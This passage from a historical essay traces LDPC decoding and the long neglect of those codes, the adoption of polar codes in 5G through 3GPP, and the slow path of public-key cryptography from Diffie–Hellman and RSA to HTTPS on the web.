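In the second round, the decoder recomputes d from the improved estimate of c. It has to leave out the second check's contribution to that estimate, because that contribution was partly based on d. Without it, c is 1 with probability 0.75. The second check now gives d a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and combining this with the original 0.4 gives 0.61.

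| Bit | Sent | From the voltage | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| b | 0 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| c | 1 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| d | 1 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| e | 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

All five bits now round to the correct values, both checks hold, and the decoder stops. The strong signals for a and b have corrected d, although neither bit shares a check with d.

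Engineers call this message passing, because the decoder sends a number along each link between a bit and a check. In 1981 Michael Tanner drew such codes as graphs, with separate kinds of points for bits and checks, and a line wherever a check covers a bit. The toy graph has no loops, so its final probabilities are exact. Real codes have loops, so evidence can travel around one and be counted again as if it were new. Forney compared this to hearing the same rumour repeatedly from the same few people. Sparse tables keep short loops rare, and Gallager also made sure that no two checks shared more than one bit.

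Each decoding round takes the same amount of work per bit at any block length, so long blocks are practical. Gallager tested a 504-bit code on an IBM 7090 with 1,000 patterns of 32 errors each. The decoder corrected 974 patterns and reported failure on the other 26. In the 1963 book, a code of that length needed 4.4 dB less power than uncoded transmission at an error rate of one in 1,000. By my reading of Gallager's scale, that puts the code 2.4 dB from Shannon's limit. NASA's concatenated code came about as close in 1977, but at a much lower error rate.

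### Rediscovery and the last decibel

Interest in LDPC codes revived after turbo codes appeared. Daniel Spielman at MIT used them to build codes with very fast encoding and decoding. David MacKay in Cambridge and Radford Neal in Toronto reinvented Gallager's codes and decoder while studying a related family of codes, and then realised they had done so.

*Near Shannon Limit Performance of Low Density Parity Check Codes* (MacKay and Neal, 1996) simulated low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes with blocks of about 13,000 to 65,000 bits on a Gaussian channel. These did substantially better than the standard convolutional and concatenated codes, and almost as well as turbo codes. Decoding took about 800 operations per bit. Whenever the decoder failed, it reported the failure instead of giving a wrong answer. MacKay and Neal concluded that "we could think of them, and decode them, thirty-five years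 ago". MacKay's 1999 paper proved that LDPC codes can reach capacity, but the proof assumed an ideal decoder that nobody could run.

What could the practical decoder achieve? Gallager had made a start on this question with a simplified version. Suppose each bit belongs to three checks of six bits each, and the channel flips a fraction p₀ of the bits. The decoder starts from the received value each time, and changes it if two other checks on that bit both fail. If a fraction pᵢ of the bits are wrong after one round, the fraction after the next is

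pᵢ₊₁ = p₀ − p₀[(1 + (1 − 2pᵢ)⁵)/2]² + (1 − p₀)[(1 − (1 − 2pᵢ)⁵)/2]².

The second term counts the wrong bits that the decoder corrects, and the third counts the right bits that it makes wrong. If the channel flips 3% of the bits, the share of wrong bits falls to 2.5%, 1.8%, 1.2%, 0.6% and on towards zero. If it flips 5%, the share rises to 5.8% and then 7.1%. Decoding succeeds below a threshold near 4%, as long as the code is long enough that loops don't interfere.

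Around 2000, Tom Richardson, Rüdiger Urbanke and colleagues developed density evolution, which does the same for the full decoder by tracking the whole distribution of messages from round to round. This let them search for codes with the best threshold. Michael Luby and colleagues had already found that codes work better when some bits belong to many more checks than others. In 2001 Sae-Young Chung, Forney, Richardson and Urbanke used both ideas to design a code whose threshold was 0.0045 dB from the limit, meaning it needed about 0.1% more power than the minimum. Some of its bits belonged to 8,000 checks. A more manageable design, with blocks of ten million bits, came within 0.04 dB of the limit in simulation.

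Products use much shorter blocks and accept a larger gap to Shannon's limit. Their designers also rely on simulation, because the threshold theorems only cover very long codes. As of 2006, according to Costello and Forney, LDPC codes with a practical decoder had been proved to reach capacity on only one channel, which erases bits but never flips them.

Standards began adopting LDPC codes within about a decade of their rediscovery. The satellite television standard DVB-S2 adopted them in 2005, 10-gigabit Ethernet followed in 2006, and Wi-Fi included them as an option in 2009. The teaching notes *LDPC Codes* also list 5G. In 2016 the mobile standards body 3GPP chose LDPC codes for 5G's data channels, where 4G had used turbo codes, and that November it chose polar codes, a newer invention, for the control channels.

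### Why did nobody use them for thirty years?

The usual explanation is hardware cost, which explains the 1960s well. Codex, a company founded in 1962 to sell codes devised by Gallager and James Massey, never seriously considered building an LDPC decoder. Costello and Forney agree that LDPC codes were too complex for the technology of the 1960s and 1970s, but find it harder to explain why the neglect continued until the mid-1990s.

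By then NASA had enough computing power for demanding decoders. When the main antenna of the Galileo probe failed to open, engineers reprogrammed the spacecraft around 1992 to use a convolutional code with 2¹⁴ states, together with Reed–Solomon codes. A Viterbi decoder for that code compares about 32,000 candidate paths for every bit. MacKay and Neal's decoder needed about 800 operations per bit. The operations are different, and a multiplication takes more computation than a comparison, but the difference is large enough to rule out a lack of computing power as the main obstacle for deep-space missions by 1990.

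Engineers may also have been satisfied with the codes they had. Gallager suggested to MacKay and Neal that people had assumed concatenated codes were better in practice. For many uses, the last 2.5 dB may not have been worth a new design. But NASA was not satisfied, since a fraction of a decibel was worth a lot of money on a deep-space mission. Its engineers worked hard to improve concatenated codes but did not adopt Gallager's, which suggests they did not know how good his were.

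MacKay writes that many people also believed no practical code of any kind could beat the cutoff rate, which is well below Shannon's limit. The cutoff rate comes from sequential decoding, another way to decode convolutional codes, which searches for the message one step at a time. Above the cutoff rate, the average amount of searching becomes infinite. For the channel with 11% errors, the cutoff rate is about 0.30, compared with a capacity of 0.50.

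Gallager had refuted this belief in 1962. He used an IBM 709 to follow the distribution of messages and found that a rate-½ LDPC code could cope with 7% errors, a level at which the cutoff rate is about 0.41. His paper had only one sentence noting that this result disproved the common conjecture, and the belief survived. According to *On the Origin of Polar Coding* (2015), people realised in the mid-1990s that LDPC codes could approach capacity with a feasible amount of computation.

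More simulation might have changed people's minds sooner. One round of decoding a 500-bit block took the IBM 7090 about a tenth of a second, and most blocks needed between 9 and 19 rounds. Gallager would have needed roughly 40 hours of computer time to observe ten failures at a failure rate of one in 10,000. Blocks of 65,000 bits, where the codes come close to the limit, would have taken over a hundred times longer. Theory could not replace simulation, because the error bounds Gallager could prove were very weak. In his book, he called for more experiments and predicted that further mathematical analysis would probably be fruitless. He later told MIT News that he'd had an inkling the codes were very good, but had also suspected they might not be.

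By the 1980s computers were fast enough for these experiments, but few people had a reason to run them. Tanner's 1981 paper pointed out that the decoders would suit parallel circuits and might compete with convolutional codes. The paper also went largely unnoticed until Niclas Wiberg came across it while finishing a thesis in 1995.

Patents cannot explain the neglect of LDPC codes, because the patents on turbo codes came at the end of it. Those patents may have helped LDPC codes afterwards, since France Télécom held rights to turbo codes while Gallager's basic scheme was too old for anyone to own. But 3G and other wireless and satellite standards adopted turbo codes despite the fees.

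Most likely, hardware held LDPC codes back until some time in the 1970s or early 1980s, and mistaken beliefs then held them back for another decade or more. Turbo codes showed that the last few decibels were within reach, and at least two groups rediscovered LDPC codes within about three years, even though turbo codes did not reduce the computation that Gallager's decoder required. Computers were also improving throughout, so the timing is not conclusive. A single large simulation in the mid-1980s could plausibly have brought the rediscovery forward by ten years.

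The milestones below include Reed–Solomon codes for comparison. The dates for majority use are rough and depend on when equipment that followed each standard became common.

| Milestone | Reed–Solomon codes | Turbo codes | LDPC codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem stated | 1948 | 1948 | 1948 |
| Theorem proved | 1960, for the number of errors corrected | 1948, that codes near capacity exist | 1948, that codes near capacity exist; 1999, that LDPC codes can reach it |
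| Efficient construction | 1960 | 1993 | 1960; performance near the limit shown in 1996 |
| Standard published | 1980, compact disc | About 2000, 3G | 2005, satellite television |
| First product | 1977, Voyager | By 2001, 3G phones | About 2005, satellite receivers |
| Majority use | 1980s, digital audio discs | About 2010, mobile data | No firm date; common in new equipment by the late 2010s |

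## How did polar codes reach the 5G standard within a decade?

Erdal Arıkan of Bilkent University introduced polar codes in 2008, and they entered the 5G standard ten years later. LDPC codes took 45 years to get from Gallager's thesis to their first standard. In 5G, polar codes protect control messages, the short instructions that specify, for example, when and on which frequencies a phone will receive data. Arıkan proved that polar codes can reach Shannon's limit with a decoder that needs little computation, but 5G phones use a different decoder, which engineers chose based on simulations.

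### How polarization works

A channel that loses half of all transmitted bits at random and delivers the rest correctly has a capacity of one half. In *Channel polarization*, Arıkan (2008) builds a code for such a channel from a step that combines two bits, a and b. The sender transmits a ⊕ b, which is 1 if exactly one of the two is 1, and then b itself. The receiver can work out a only if both transmissions arrive, which happens a quarter of the time, so a has a loss rate of 0.75. Once the receiver knows a, either transmission reveals b, so b has a loss rate of 0.25.

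The step turns any loss rate ε into a worse one, 2ε − ε², and a better one, ε², and leaves the average unchanged. Repeating it on two copies of each result gives four positions, then eight:

| Positions | Loss rates |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.9375, 0.5625, 0.4375, 0.0625 |
| 8 | 0.996, 0.879, 0.809, 0.316, 0.684, 0.191, 0.121, 0.004 |

The sender puts data on the good positions and fixed bits, usually zeros, on the bad ones. The receiver already has the fixed bits, so it doesn't matter that those positions are unreliable. With four positions and two data bits, c and d, the first two positions hold zeros and the sender transmits c ⊕ d twice and d twice. The receiver can find c if at least one copy of c ⊕ d and one copy of d arrive. Once it has c, it can find d from any of the four transmissions. This is a poor code because c is still lost 44% of the time.

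Longer blocks do better because the loss rates move closer to 0 or 1, which Arıkan calls polarization. Arıkan proved that the share of nearly perfect positions approaches the channel's capacity, here one half. The theorem also covers channels that flip bits or add Gaussian noise. The decoder in the proof, called successive cancellation, decides the bits in order and uses each decision in making later ones. Encoding and decoding a block of N bits each take on the order of N log N operations. A 1,024-bit block needs ten rounds, each covering the whole block.

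*On the Origin of Polar Coding* traces the idea to Arıkan's doctoral work in the 1980s on sequential decoding and its cutoff rate. Mark Pinsker and James Massey had each found ways to exceed that rate by combining channels and splitting them again. Arıkan wanted a practical version to use with a convolutional code, then found that polarization worked so well that the convolutional code was unnecessary. The decade between the 2008 paper and the 5G standard therefore followed some two decades of earlier thinking.

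### Why the proved decoder was not good enough

The theorem describes what happens as blocks grow without limit, and polarization is slow. Only four of the 16 positions in the example above have loss rates within one percentage point of 0 or 1. Arıkan's bound on the chance of decoding a block wrongly shrinks like N^(−1/4), where N is the block length, so halving it takes blocks 16 times as long. Arıkan and Telatar soon proved a much better bound, but it also concerns very long blocks.

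At practical lengths, polar codes did worse than good LDPC codes. Tal and Vardy (2012), in *List Decoding of Polar Codes*, suspected that both the codes and their decoder, successive cancellation, were to blame. Successive cancellation never revises a decision, so one early mistake can cause later ones. Tal and Vardy's decoder keeps a list of up to L partial messages. At each data bit, it extends every message with a 0 and with a 1, then keeps only the L most likely results. This takes about L times as much computation as successive cancellation.

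In simulations with 2,048-bit blocks, a list of 32 candidates performed almost as well as an ideal decoder that always finds the most likely codeword. Polar codes still performed worse than LDPC codes, so Tal and Vardy concluded that the codes themselves were weak too. They noticed that when decoding failed, the correct message was often on the final list but was not the most likely candidate. So they used a few data positions, 16 of 1,024 in their test, for a checksum computed from the rest of the message, and had the receiver choose the most likely candidate whose checksum was correct. The result was comparable to an LDPC code from the WiMAX wireless standard, though Tal and Vardy acknowledged that some other LDPC codes of that length did better.

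*An Adaptive Successive Cancellation List Decoder for Polar Codes* (2012) helps explain why adding a short checksum had such a large effect. In a 2,048-bit polar code, the closest codewords differ in only 16 places, so noise can easily turn one into another. Most of the 16-bit checksums tested in the paper ruled out all the closest pairs and raised the minimum difference to 32 places.

Arıkan's theorem does not cover this list decoder. It concerns successive cancellation without a checksum, as block length grows without limit, with data positions chosen for each channel. 5G's polar codes have at most 1,024 positions, and one ranking of those positions serves every channel. Arıkan also proved a bound for blocks of any fixed length by adding up the loss rates of the data positions, but that bound is for successive cancellation too. Engineers rely on simulated error rates for the list decoder.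 Every 5G phone uses polar codes, but the capacity theorem is not a deployed guarantee in the strict sense, because nobody relies on it at the parameters 5G uses.

### The 3GPP decision

In 2016 the companies in 3GPP had to choose codes for 5G's data and control channels. 4G used turbo codes for data and convolutional codes for control. By August the camps looked roughly like this:

| Channel | Proposal | Backers included |
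|---|---|---|
| Data | LDPC codes | Qualcomm, Samsung, Nokia, Intel |
| Data | Turbo codes, with LDPC codes for high speeds | Ericsson, LG, Orange |
| Data | Polar codes | Huawei, China Mobile, Vodafone, Deutsche Telekom |
| Control | Convolutional codes | Ericsson, Nokia, LG |
| Control | Polar codes | Huawei, MediaTek, Vodafone, Deutsche Telekom |

Two days before the October meeting in Lisbon, Huawei (2016) announced a field trial in which polar codes carried 27 gigabits per second. Opponents of polar codes, including AccelerComm, a British company that designs decoders, and Ericsson, were not persuaded. Their joint proposal to the meeting, *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016), pointed out that polar codes had no commercial implementations and called them a significant risk.

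At the Lisbon meeting, 3GPP chose LDPC codes for large data blocks. An LDPC decoder can work on many bits at once, while successive cancellation must decode them in order, which is a serious handicap at gigabit speeds. Several companies had also estimated that LDPC decoders would need less chip area and energy. 3GPP left the choice for small data blocks open until its November meeting in Reno, where it chose LDPC codes for all data blocks and polar codes for the control channels, except for control messages of only a few bits.

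Polar codes suit control messages, which are short. Decoding the bits in order therefore takes little time, and LDPC codes lose much of their advantage because loops are harder to avoid in small codes. Huawei and its allies reported that polar codes needed 1.5 dB less power than convolutional codes at equal complexity. Supporters of convolutional codes reported that theirs were best for messages of 10 to 100 bits. Each side had run its own simulations and had an interest in the result. With some turbo and LDPC codes, the error rate falls steeply as the signal gets stronger, then almost stops falling at a level called the error floor. Polar codes showed no error floor, which matters because a phone that misses a control message may also miss the data it points to.

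The outcome also gave both main camps something. Signals Research Group's *The Politics of 5G Standardization* (2016), by analysts who attended the Reno meetings, is subtitled "An Eleventh Hour Kumbaya, or Rock-Paper-Scissors". Polar codes were a reasonable choice for control messages on technical merit, but it is less clear that they would have won without so many companies behind them.

### From a code to a specification

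A lot of engineering remained after the vote. *Design of Polar Codes in 5G New Radio* (Bioglio, Condo and Land, 2018) describes what 3GPP added.

The good positions depend on the channel and the block length, and recalculating them for each message would take too long. Arıkan had found an efficient exact method only for channels that erase bits. 3GPP instead used theory and extensive simulation to produce a single ranking of positions, and devices read the ranking for every shorter code from it.

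Polar codes also come only in lengths that are powers of two, while a control message has to fill whatever space the network gives it. Adjusting the length to fit is called rate matching. To fill 100 bits, the sender can build a 128-bit codeword and leave out 28 bits. With puncturing, the receiver treats the missing bits as erased. As a result, 28 of the encoder's input positions can't carry data, so the sender sets them to fixed values. With shortening, the sender makes sure the missing bits are zeros, and the receiver knows this in advance. Puncturing works better when data makes up a small share of the transmitted bits, and shortening works better when the share is large. If the space is longer than the codeword, the sender repeats bits.

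Interleaving changes the order of bits. For messages to the phone, it spreads out the checksum bits so that the decoder can stop early when a check fails. For messages from the phone, a different interleaver shuffles the coded bits before transmission, which helps when each radio symbol carries several bits.

Tal and Vardy's university had meanwhile patented the list decoder and checksum. The US patent was issued in November 2016, the same month as the Reno decision, and UC San Diego (2018) announced a non-exclusive licence to Samsung two years later. Samsung had backed LDPC codes for data, but anyone making 5G phones now needed a polar decoder. Huawei also holds patents essential to 5G and, according to eeNews Europe, has committed to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The basic patents on LDPC codes have expired, as ABI Research points out, so polar codes probably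 cost more in royalties. Royalties did not stop standards bodies from adopting polar codes for 5G or turbo codes for 3G. The prospect of royalties may even have helped by giving companies a reason to pay for development.

### Why was it so fast?

Mobile networks get a new radio design about once a decade, and polar codes were ready before the 5G design was settled. Turbo codes were also ready in time for 3G, and went from first presentation to standard in about seven years without a proof that they reached capacity. Timing therefore seems to have mattered more than the theorem. Good timing was not enough by itself, since LDPC codes were well known by the time 4G was designed, and 4G kept turbo codes.

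3GPP's procedures let a newcomer compete by having companies agree on the block lengths, code rates and channel models for their simulations. AccelerComm and others' *Observations on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016) quotes the chairman's notes from August, under which companies were to agree on the observations behind the decision as well as on the code. Gallager had no forum that obliged rival companies to compare his codes with theirs.

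Chips were also cheap enough by then to decode polar codes. In its comparisons, 3GPP mostly assumed a decoder with a list of eight candidates, which a phone can handle for short messages. AccelerComm's *On the maturity of polar decoders* (2016) surveyed more than 150 hardware implementations, eight years after Arıkan's paper. These showed that a decoder was feasible, though they were not products.

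The importance of Huawei's sponsorship is harder to judge. eeNews Europe reported that when the company gave Arıkan a medal, he said polar codes would have taken at least a decade to become a standard without its vision and technical work. He may have been generous because he was accepting an award, but Huawei did run trials and assemble a coalition for a code with no commercial record. Arıkan has given similar credit to Tal and Vardy, and told UC San Diego that polar codes in their original form were not competitive. Tal and Vardy's decoder was probably indispensable, because no sponsor could have won the comparisons using successive cancellation alone.

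The theorem may have contributed most by attracting researchers like Vardy. He recalled that others at first saw polar codes as mostly of theoretical interest, while he wanted to make them practical from the start. Arıkan's paper also gave him a working encoder and decoder to improve, which Shannon's proof had not provided.

### Polar codes in 6G

3GPP began its 6G study in 2025 with polar and LDPC codes as the baseline (*FL summary #2 for AI 11.4.1 on Control Channel Coding*, 2025). By June 2026, according to Ericsson's *6G standardization timeline, key milestones, and RAN decisions*, 3GPP had agreed to reuse most of 5G's coding but still had to discuss smaller improvements for control messages. RCR Wireless (2026) likewise lists LDPC codes for data and polar codes for control. 3GPP plans to finish the first 6G specifications by early 2029, and Ericsson expects commercial systems in 2030.

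Most of the remaining work concerns longer messages. *Partially Polarized Polar Codes* (2026) notes that control messages will probably grow, while the polar decoders in phones are already close to practical hardware limits. 3GPP agreed in February 2026 on how to test ways of splitting uplink control messages of more than 1,706 bits. *A Reinforcement Learning Based Universal Sequence Design for Polar Codes* (2026) uses machine learning to rank positions for codes beyond 5G's. A white paper, *Towards a Unified Coding Scheme for 6G* (2026), argues for replacing 5G's split between polar and LDPC codes with a single scheme based on one or the other.

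Polar codes now benefit from the caution about new codes that once counted against them. A code published in 2018 would have been eight years old in 2026, as polar codes were in 2016, but it would have had to compete with two established codes that every manufacturer already knew how to build. Redesigning the standard each decade therefore does not guarantee an opportunity for new mathematics.

| Milestone | Polar codes |
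|---|---|
| Problem stated | 1948 |
| Theorem proved | 2008 |
| Efficient construction | 2008 for successive cancellation; 2011 for the list decoder |
| Standard published | 2018, after 3GPP's choice in 2016 |
| First product | 2019, 5G phones and networks |
| Majority use | All 5G phones from 2019; no firm date for mobile phones as a whole |

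## How did public-key cryptography get from a paper into web browsers?

Researchers first publicly described public-key cryptography in 1976, and Netscape built it into a web browser about 18 years later. For many years it mainly protected passwords and card numbers, and in early 2013 most web traffic was still unencrypted. Websites work without encryption, so each site's owner had to decide that it was worth the trouble, whereas a phone cannot use a 5G network without polar codes.

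### Agreeing on a key in public

Before 1976, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages first had to share a secret key, which someone had to deliver, for example by courier. Each pair of people in a network needed its own key, so a network of n people needed n(n − 1)/2 keys. *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography* (Diffie, 1988) gives the totals as about 5,000 keys for 100 subscribers and half a million for 1,000.

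*New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976) showed how two strangers can agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper listens. Suppose Alice and Bob openly choose the prime 19 and the base 2.

1. Alice picks the secret number 5. She computes 2⁵ = 32, divides by 19, and sends Bob the remainder, 13.
2. Bob picks the secret number 7. He computes 2⁷ = 128 and sends Alice the remainder, 14.
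3. Alice raises 14 to the power 5 and gets the remainder 10.
4. Bob raises 13 to the power 7 and also gets 10.

The results match because both are the remainder when 2³⁵ is divided by 19. The eavesdropper sees 13 and 14, and has to work out which power of 2 leaves one of those remainders. With the prime 19, there are only 18 powers to try. Diffie and Hellman calculated that with a 200-bit prime, Alice needs at most 400 multiplications for each step, while the eavesdropper needs about 10³⁰ operations by the best method they knew.

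Diffie and Hellman could not prove that no faster attack existed, and researchers soon found one. By the formula in Diffie's 1988 paper, that attack needs only about 2 × 10¹¹ operations to break a key exchange that uses a 200-bit prime. Restoring the original security margin required a prime of about 1,000 bits.

The 1976 paper also proposed public-key encryption, in which Bob publishes one key for encrypting messages to him and keeps another for decrypting them. Diffie and Hellman could not build a practical version and called the problem "still largely open".

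Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found a working public-key scheme at MIT in April 1977. In *On the growth of cryptography*, Rivest (2026) recalls that he and Shamir proposed many schemes and Adleman broke most of them. The scheme that survived was RSA. To use it, Bob might choose the primes 3 and 11 and publish their product, 33, along with the exponent 3. To send him the number 4, Alice computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. Bob raises 31 to his secret exponent, 7, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which is Alice's number.

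Bob's exponent works because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Anyone who can factor 33 can find the 7 in the same way, which is why real keys use primes so large that nobody knows how to factor their product. Bob can also sign a message by raising it to his secret exponent, and anyone can check the signature with his public one. In *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems* (1978), Rivest, Shamir and Adleman already had electronic mail and electronic payments in mind.

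### Why the earlier discovery at GCHQ led nowhere

Cryptographers at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had found both methods first. Ellis writes in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that the armed forces struggled to manage huge quantities of keys in the 1960s. Everyone, including him, thought it obvious that secret communication required a shared secret, so nobody looked for an alternative. Then he read a wartime Bell Telephone report about a phone line on which the listener adds noise and afterwards subtracts it. An eavesdropper hears only the noise, and the speaker needs no key.

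Ellis worked out that two people could communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. His proof used look-up tables far too large to build, and in *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption* (1970) he claimed only that a solution existed in theory. His number theory was weak, so he left the practical version to colleagues. Cocks (1973) described what is essentially RSA in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*. Two months later, Williamson (1974) described a scheme based on exponentiation in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*. He then found the simpler key exchange that Diffie and Hellman later published. GCHQ did not disclose any of this work until December 1997.

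Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that GCHQ never understood what it had invented. An army is a fixed hierarchy whose members seldom need to talk privately to strangers, and the British inventors did not think of digital signatures. Schneier overstates the case when he adds that they did not see a solution to key management, since Ellis's account starts from that problem. But most of the later demand for public-key cryptography did come from strangers doing business.

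The inventors also had technical doubts. Williamson (1976), in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, guessed that one exchange would take about five minutes on a minicomputer. He had come to "doubt the whole theory of non-secret encryption" because he had no proof that his method was secure. Diffie and Hellman had no proof either, but they published, so anyone could test their assumption or improve on their work.

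A preprint by Diffie and Hellman soon brought them help from Ralph Merkle, who had proposed a way to agree on a key in public as a Berkeley student in 1974. In his scheme, Alice sends Bob a million puzzles, each with a key hidden inside, and Bob solves one at random. Diffie estimated that this takes the two of them a few minutes, while an eavesdropper, who doesn't know which puzzle Bob chose, needs about a year. Merkle's lecturer could not follow the proposal, and Merkle had failed to get it published when he came across the preprint and wrote to Diffie and Hellman. His version separated key agreement from signatures, two problems Diffie had been trying to solve together. Hellman found the key exchange in May 1976.

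RSA came 16 months after Diffie and Hellman first circulated their idea, while GCHQ took almost four years to get from Ellis's report to Cocks's. The difference may be partly luck, but many more people had heard of the problem once it was public. Ellis told Diffie "you did more with it than we did" when they met in 1982, according to The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*.

### What was still missing in 1978

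Diffie and Hellman imagined a public directory of keys, and warned that it must be protected from tampering. An attacker who replaces Bob's key with their own can read everything people send to Bob. In 1978 Loren Kohnfelder proposed certificates in his MIT bachelor's thesis. A trusted authority signs a statement that a key belongs to a name, and anyone with the authority's public key can check the signature. The usual certificate format, X.509, dates from 1988, and companies began selling certificates to websites in the mid-1990s.

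RSA in its basic form also leaks information. An eavesdropper who knows that Alice will send either 4 or 5 can encrypt both with Bob's public key, which gives 31 and 26, and see which one Alice sent. Goldwasser and Micali's 1982 definition of message privacy rules out any scheme with this flaw. Their own scheme avoided the flaw by adding randomness, but it turned each bit of the message into a number as long as the key.

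Engineers found a more efficient remedy called padding, which mixes random bytes into the message before encrypting it. RSA Data Security, the company that sold the method, published a padding format in the early 1990s without a security proof. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher of Bell Labs showed that an attacker could decrypt a message padded this way by sending a server about a million altered versions and noting which ones it rejected. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway had published a padding method with a security reduction in 1994, but web encryption kept the old format and added countermeasures. The lack of a proof made early products less safe but did not delay them, because their makers did not wait for one.

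Choosing a key size was difficult because attacks kept improving. In 1977 Rivest and his colleagues offered $100 to anyone who could decrypt a message protected by a 129-digit number, and estimated that decryption would take 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers collaborating over the internet decrypted it in 1994. Recommended key sizes have therefore been provisional. In 2011, for example, NIST told US agencies to stop signing with 1,024-bit RSA keys after 2013.

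Computers were also slow at this kind of arithmetic. Kochanski, who worked on public-key systems at the time, recalls that speed was an urgent problem in 1981. By 2010, encryption accounted for less than 1% of the processor load on the servers that handled Gmail's traffic, according to Google.

Above all, few people had a use for public-key cryptography at first. In 1978 hardly anyone outside universities, the armed forces and large companies had access to a computer network. Shopping on the web, which began in the mid-1990s, gave millions of people a reason to send card numbers to businesses they had never dealt with.

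### Notes, PGP and SSL

Lotus Notes, an office program for email and shared documents, brought RSA to a mass market in 1989. Each company issued certificates to its own staff, which avoided the problem of establishing trust between strangers.

In 1991, Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in response to a US Senate bill that called on communications companies to make sure the government could read messages. PGP has no central authority, so its users sign the keys of people they know and decide for themselves whose signatures to trust. That was too much work for most people, so PGP remained a tool for enthusiasts and people with a strong need for secrecy.

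Netscape's SSL, which the company designed in 1994 and released with its browser by early 1995, asked nothing of the user. When someone opened a secure page:

1. The website sent its certificate.
2. The browser checked the authority's signature, using a public key that came with the browser.
3. The browser picked a random secret, encrypted it with the website's RSA key, and sent it.
4. Both sides used the secret to derive keys for a conventional cipher, which is much faster than RSA, and encrypted the page with that.

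The IETF published TLS, a revised version of SSL, as a standard in 1999. Web traffic sent over SSL or TLS is called HTTPS, and unencrypted web traffic is called HTTP.

### Export controls and the patent

For most of the 1990s, US law treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export, so Netscape made an international version of its browser with 40-bit keys for the conventional cipher, compared with 128-bit keys in the American version. There are only about a trillion 40-bit keys. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, found one in eight days using idle computers. In 1996 Lotus got permission to export software with 64-bit keys by encrypting 24 bits of each key so that the NSA could read them, which left the agency 40 bits to search. US prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years because PGP had spread abroad, then dropped the case.

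Britain considered restrictions too. Before the 1997 election, GCHQ was urging the government to ban public-key encryption unless it held everyone's private keys, according to Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret*.

MIT patented RSA in the United States in 1983 and licensed it to RSA Data Security. American programmers needed the company's permission to use the method, which particularly hindered free software. The inventors had published before applying, so they could not patent it in most other countries. The US government relaxed its export rules in January 2000, and Living Internet's *Public Key Cryptography (PKC) History* dates the patent's end to that September.

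These restrictions left foreign users with weak encryption and discouraged people from building encryption into free software. But online shops adopted SSL despite them, and most web traffic remained unencrypted for more than twelve years after the restrictions ended.

### The web in early 2013

The best figure for HTTPS use in 2013 comes from Trevisan's *Five Years at the Edge*, a study of traffic at an Italian internet provider. HTTPS made up around 10% of what home customers downloaded. File-sharing programs accounted for about 20%, and unencrypted HTTP for most of the rest. Excluding file sharing, roughly one-eighth of web traffic was encrypted.

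Other measurements differ, mostly because they count different things. Naylor, Finamore and colleagues (2014), in *The Cost of the “S” in HTTPS*, followed about 25,000 home customers of a European provider from April 2012. According to APNIC's *The Cost of The “S” in HTTPS* (2014), their chart shows HTTPS starting at about 18% of connections but under 10% of data, because encrypted connections tended to carry small items. *https is taking over mobile* (2014) gives about 5% as typical for mobile networks around 2012.

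The network equipment company Sandvine reported much lower shares of encrypted traffic for early 2013, at 2.29% in North America and 1.47% in Europe (SiliconANGLE, *The Internet strikes back*, 2014). Sandvine's figures are probably too low, because its SSL category leaves out some major applications that also encrypt their traffic (Sandvine, *Encrypted Internet Traffic*). Page visits would better measure what users experience, but the browser records in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) begin only in 2014. Even the highest of these figures leaves a large majority of traffic unencrypted.

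Website owners still faced obstacles to adopting encryption. Naylor and colleagues found certificates that cost up to $1,999 a year. They also loaded the 500 most popular websites 20 times each with and without encryption. Encryption added more than half a second to the loading time of about 90% of the sites on a 3G connection and 40% on fibre. Much of this delay came from extra messages that the browser and server exchange before the server sends the page, and faster processors cannot eliminate that part. According to Timelines' *Timeline of HTTPS adoption*, a site also could not switch completely to HTTPS until the advertising services it relied on supported it.

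Site owners paid these costs, while the risk fell mainly on users, who rarely noticed it. Many sites encrypted only the login page, then identified the user by a cookie, a short piece of text that the browser sent unencrypted with every later request. In October 2010 Eric Butler released Firesheep, a browser add-on that let anyone on the same open Wi-Fi network copy these cookies and take over other people's accounts. Facebook offered full encryption as an option a few months later, but did not make it the default for all users until April 2013. The share of encrypted connections in Naylor and colleagues' data jumped that month. Facebook needed no new mathematics for the change, and Gmail had shown three years earlier that servers could handle the load.

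### How much of the delay was mathematical?

Missing mathematics clearly delayed public-key encryption only until 1977. For the next 17 years or so, the effects of slow computers and the lack of a suitable network are hard to separate, and the patent overlapped with both from 1983. Towards the end of that period, the lack of a network probably mattered more than computer speed, because Lotus Notes was already running RSA on office computers five years before Netscape designed SSL. Law and patents had their greatest effect between 1991 and 2000, mostly by making protection weaker or harder to obtain. From 2000 until early 2013, the main causes of delay were cost and weak demand.

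Better mathematics might still have shortened that last period. A protocol that needed fewer messages before each page would have removed one of site owners' reasons for not using encryption. Elliptic curves, which allow shorter keys, were available but little used on the web. But neither would have given a reason to buy a certificate to owners who saw no need for encryption.

| Milestone | Public-key cryptography on the web |
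|---|---|
| Problem stated | 1976 in public; by 1970 at GCHQ |
| Theorem proved | 1977, that RSA decryption recovers the message; 1982, first public-key scheme proved to meet Goldwasser and Micali's definition of message privacy, under a hardness assumption; the hardness assumptions remain unproved |
| Efficient construction | 1976 for key exchange; 1977 for RSA |
| Standard published | 1988 for certificates; 1999 for TLS |
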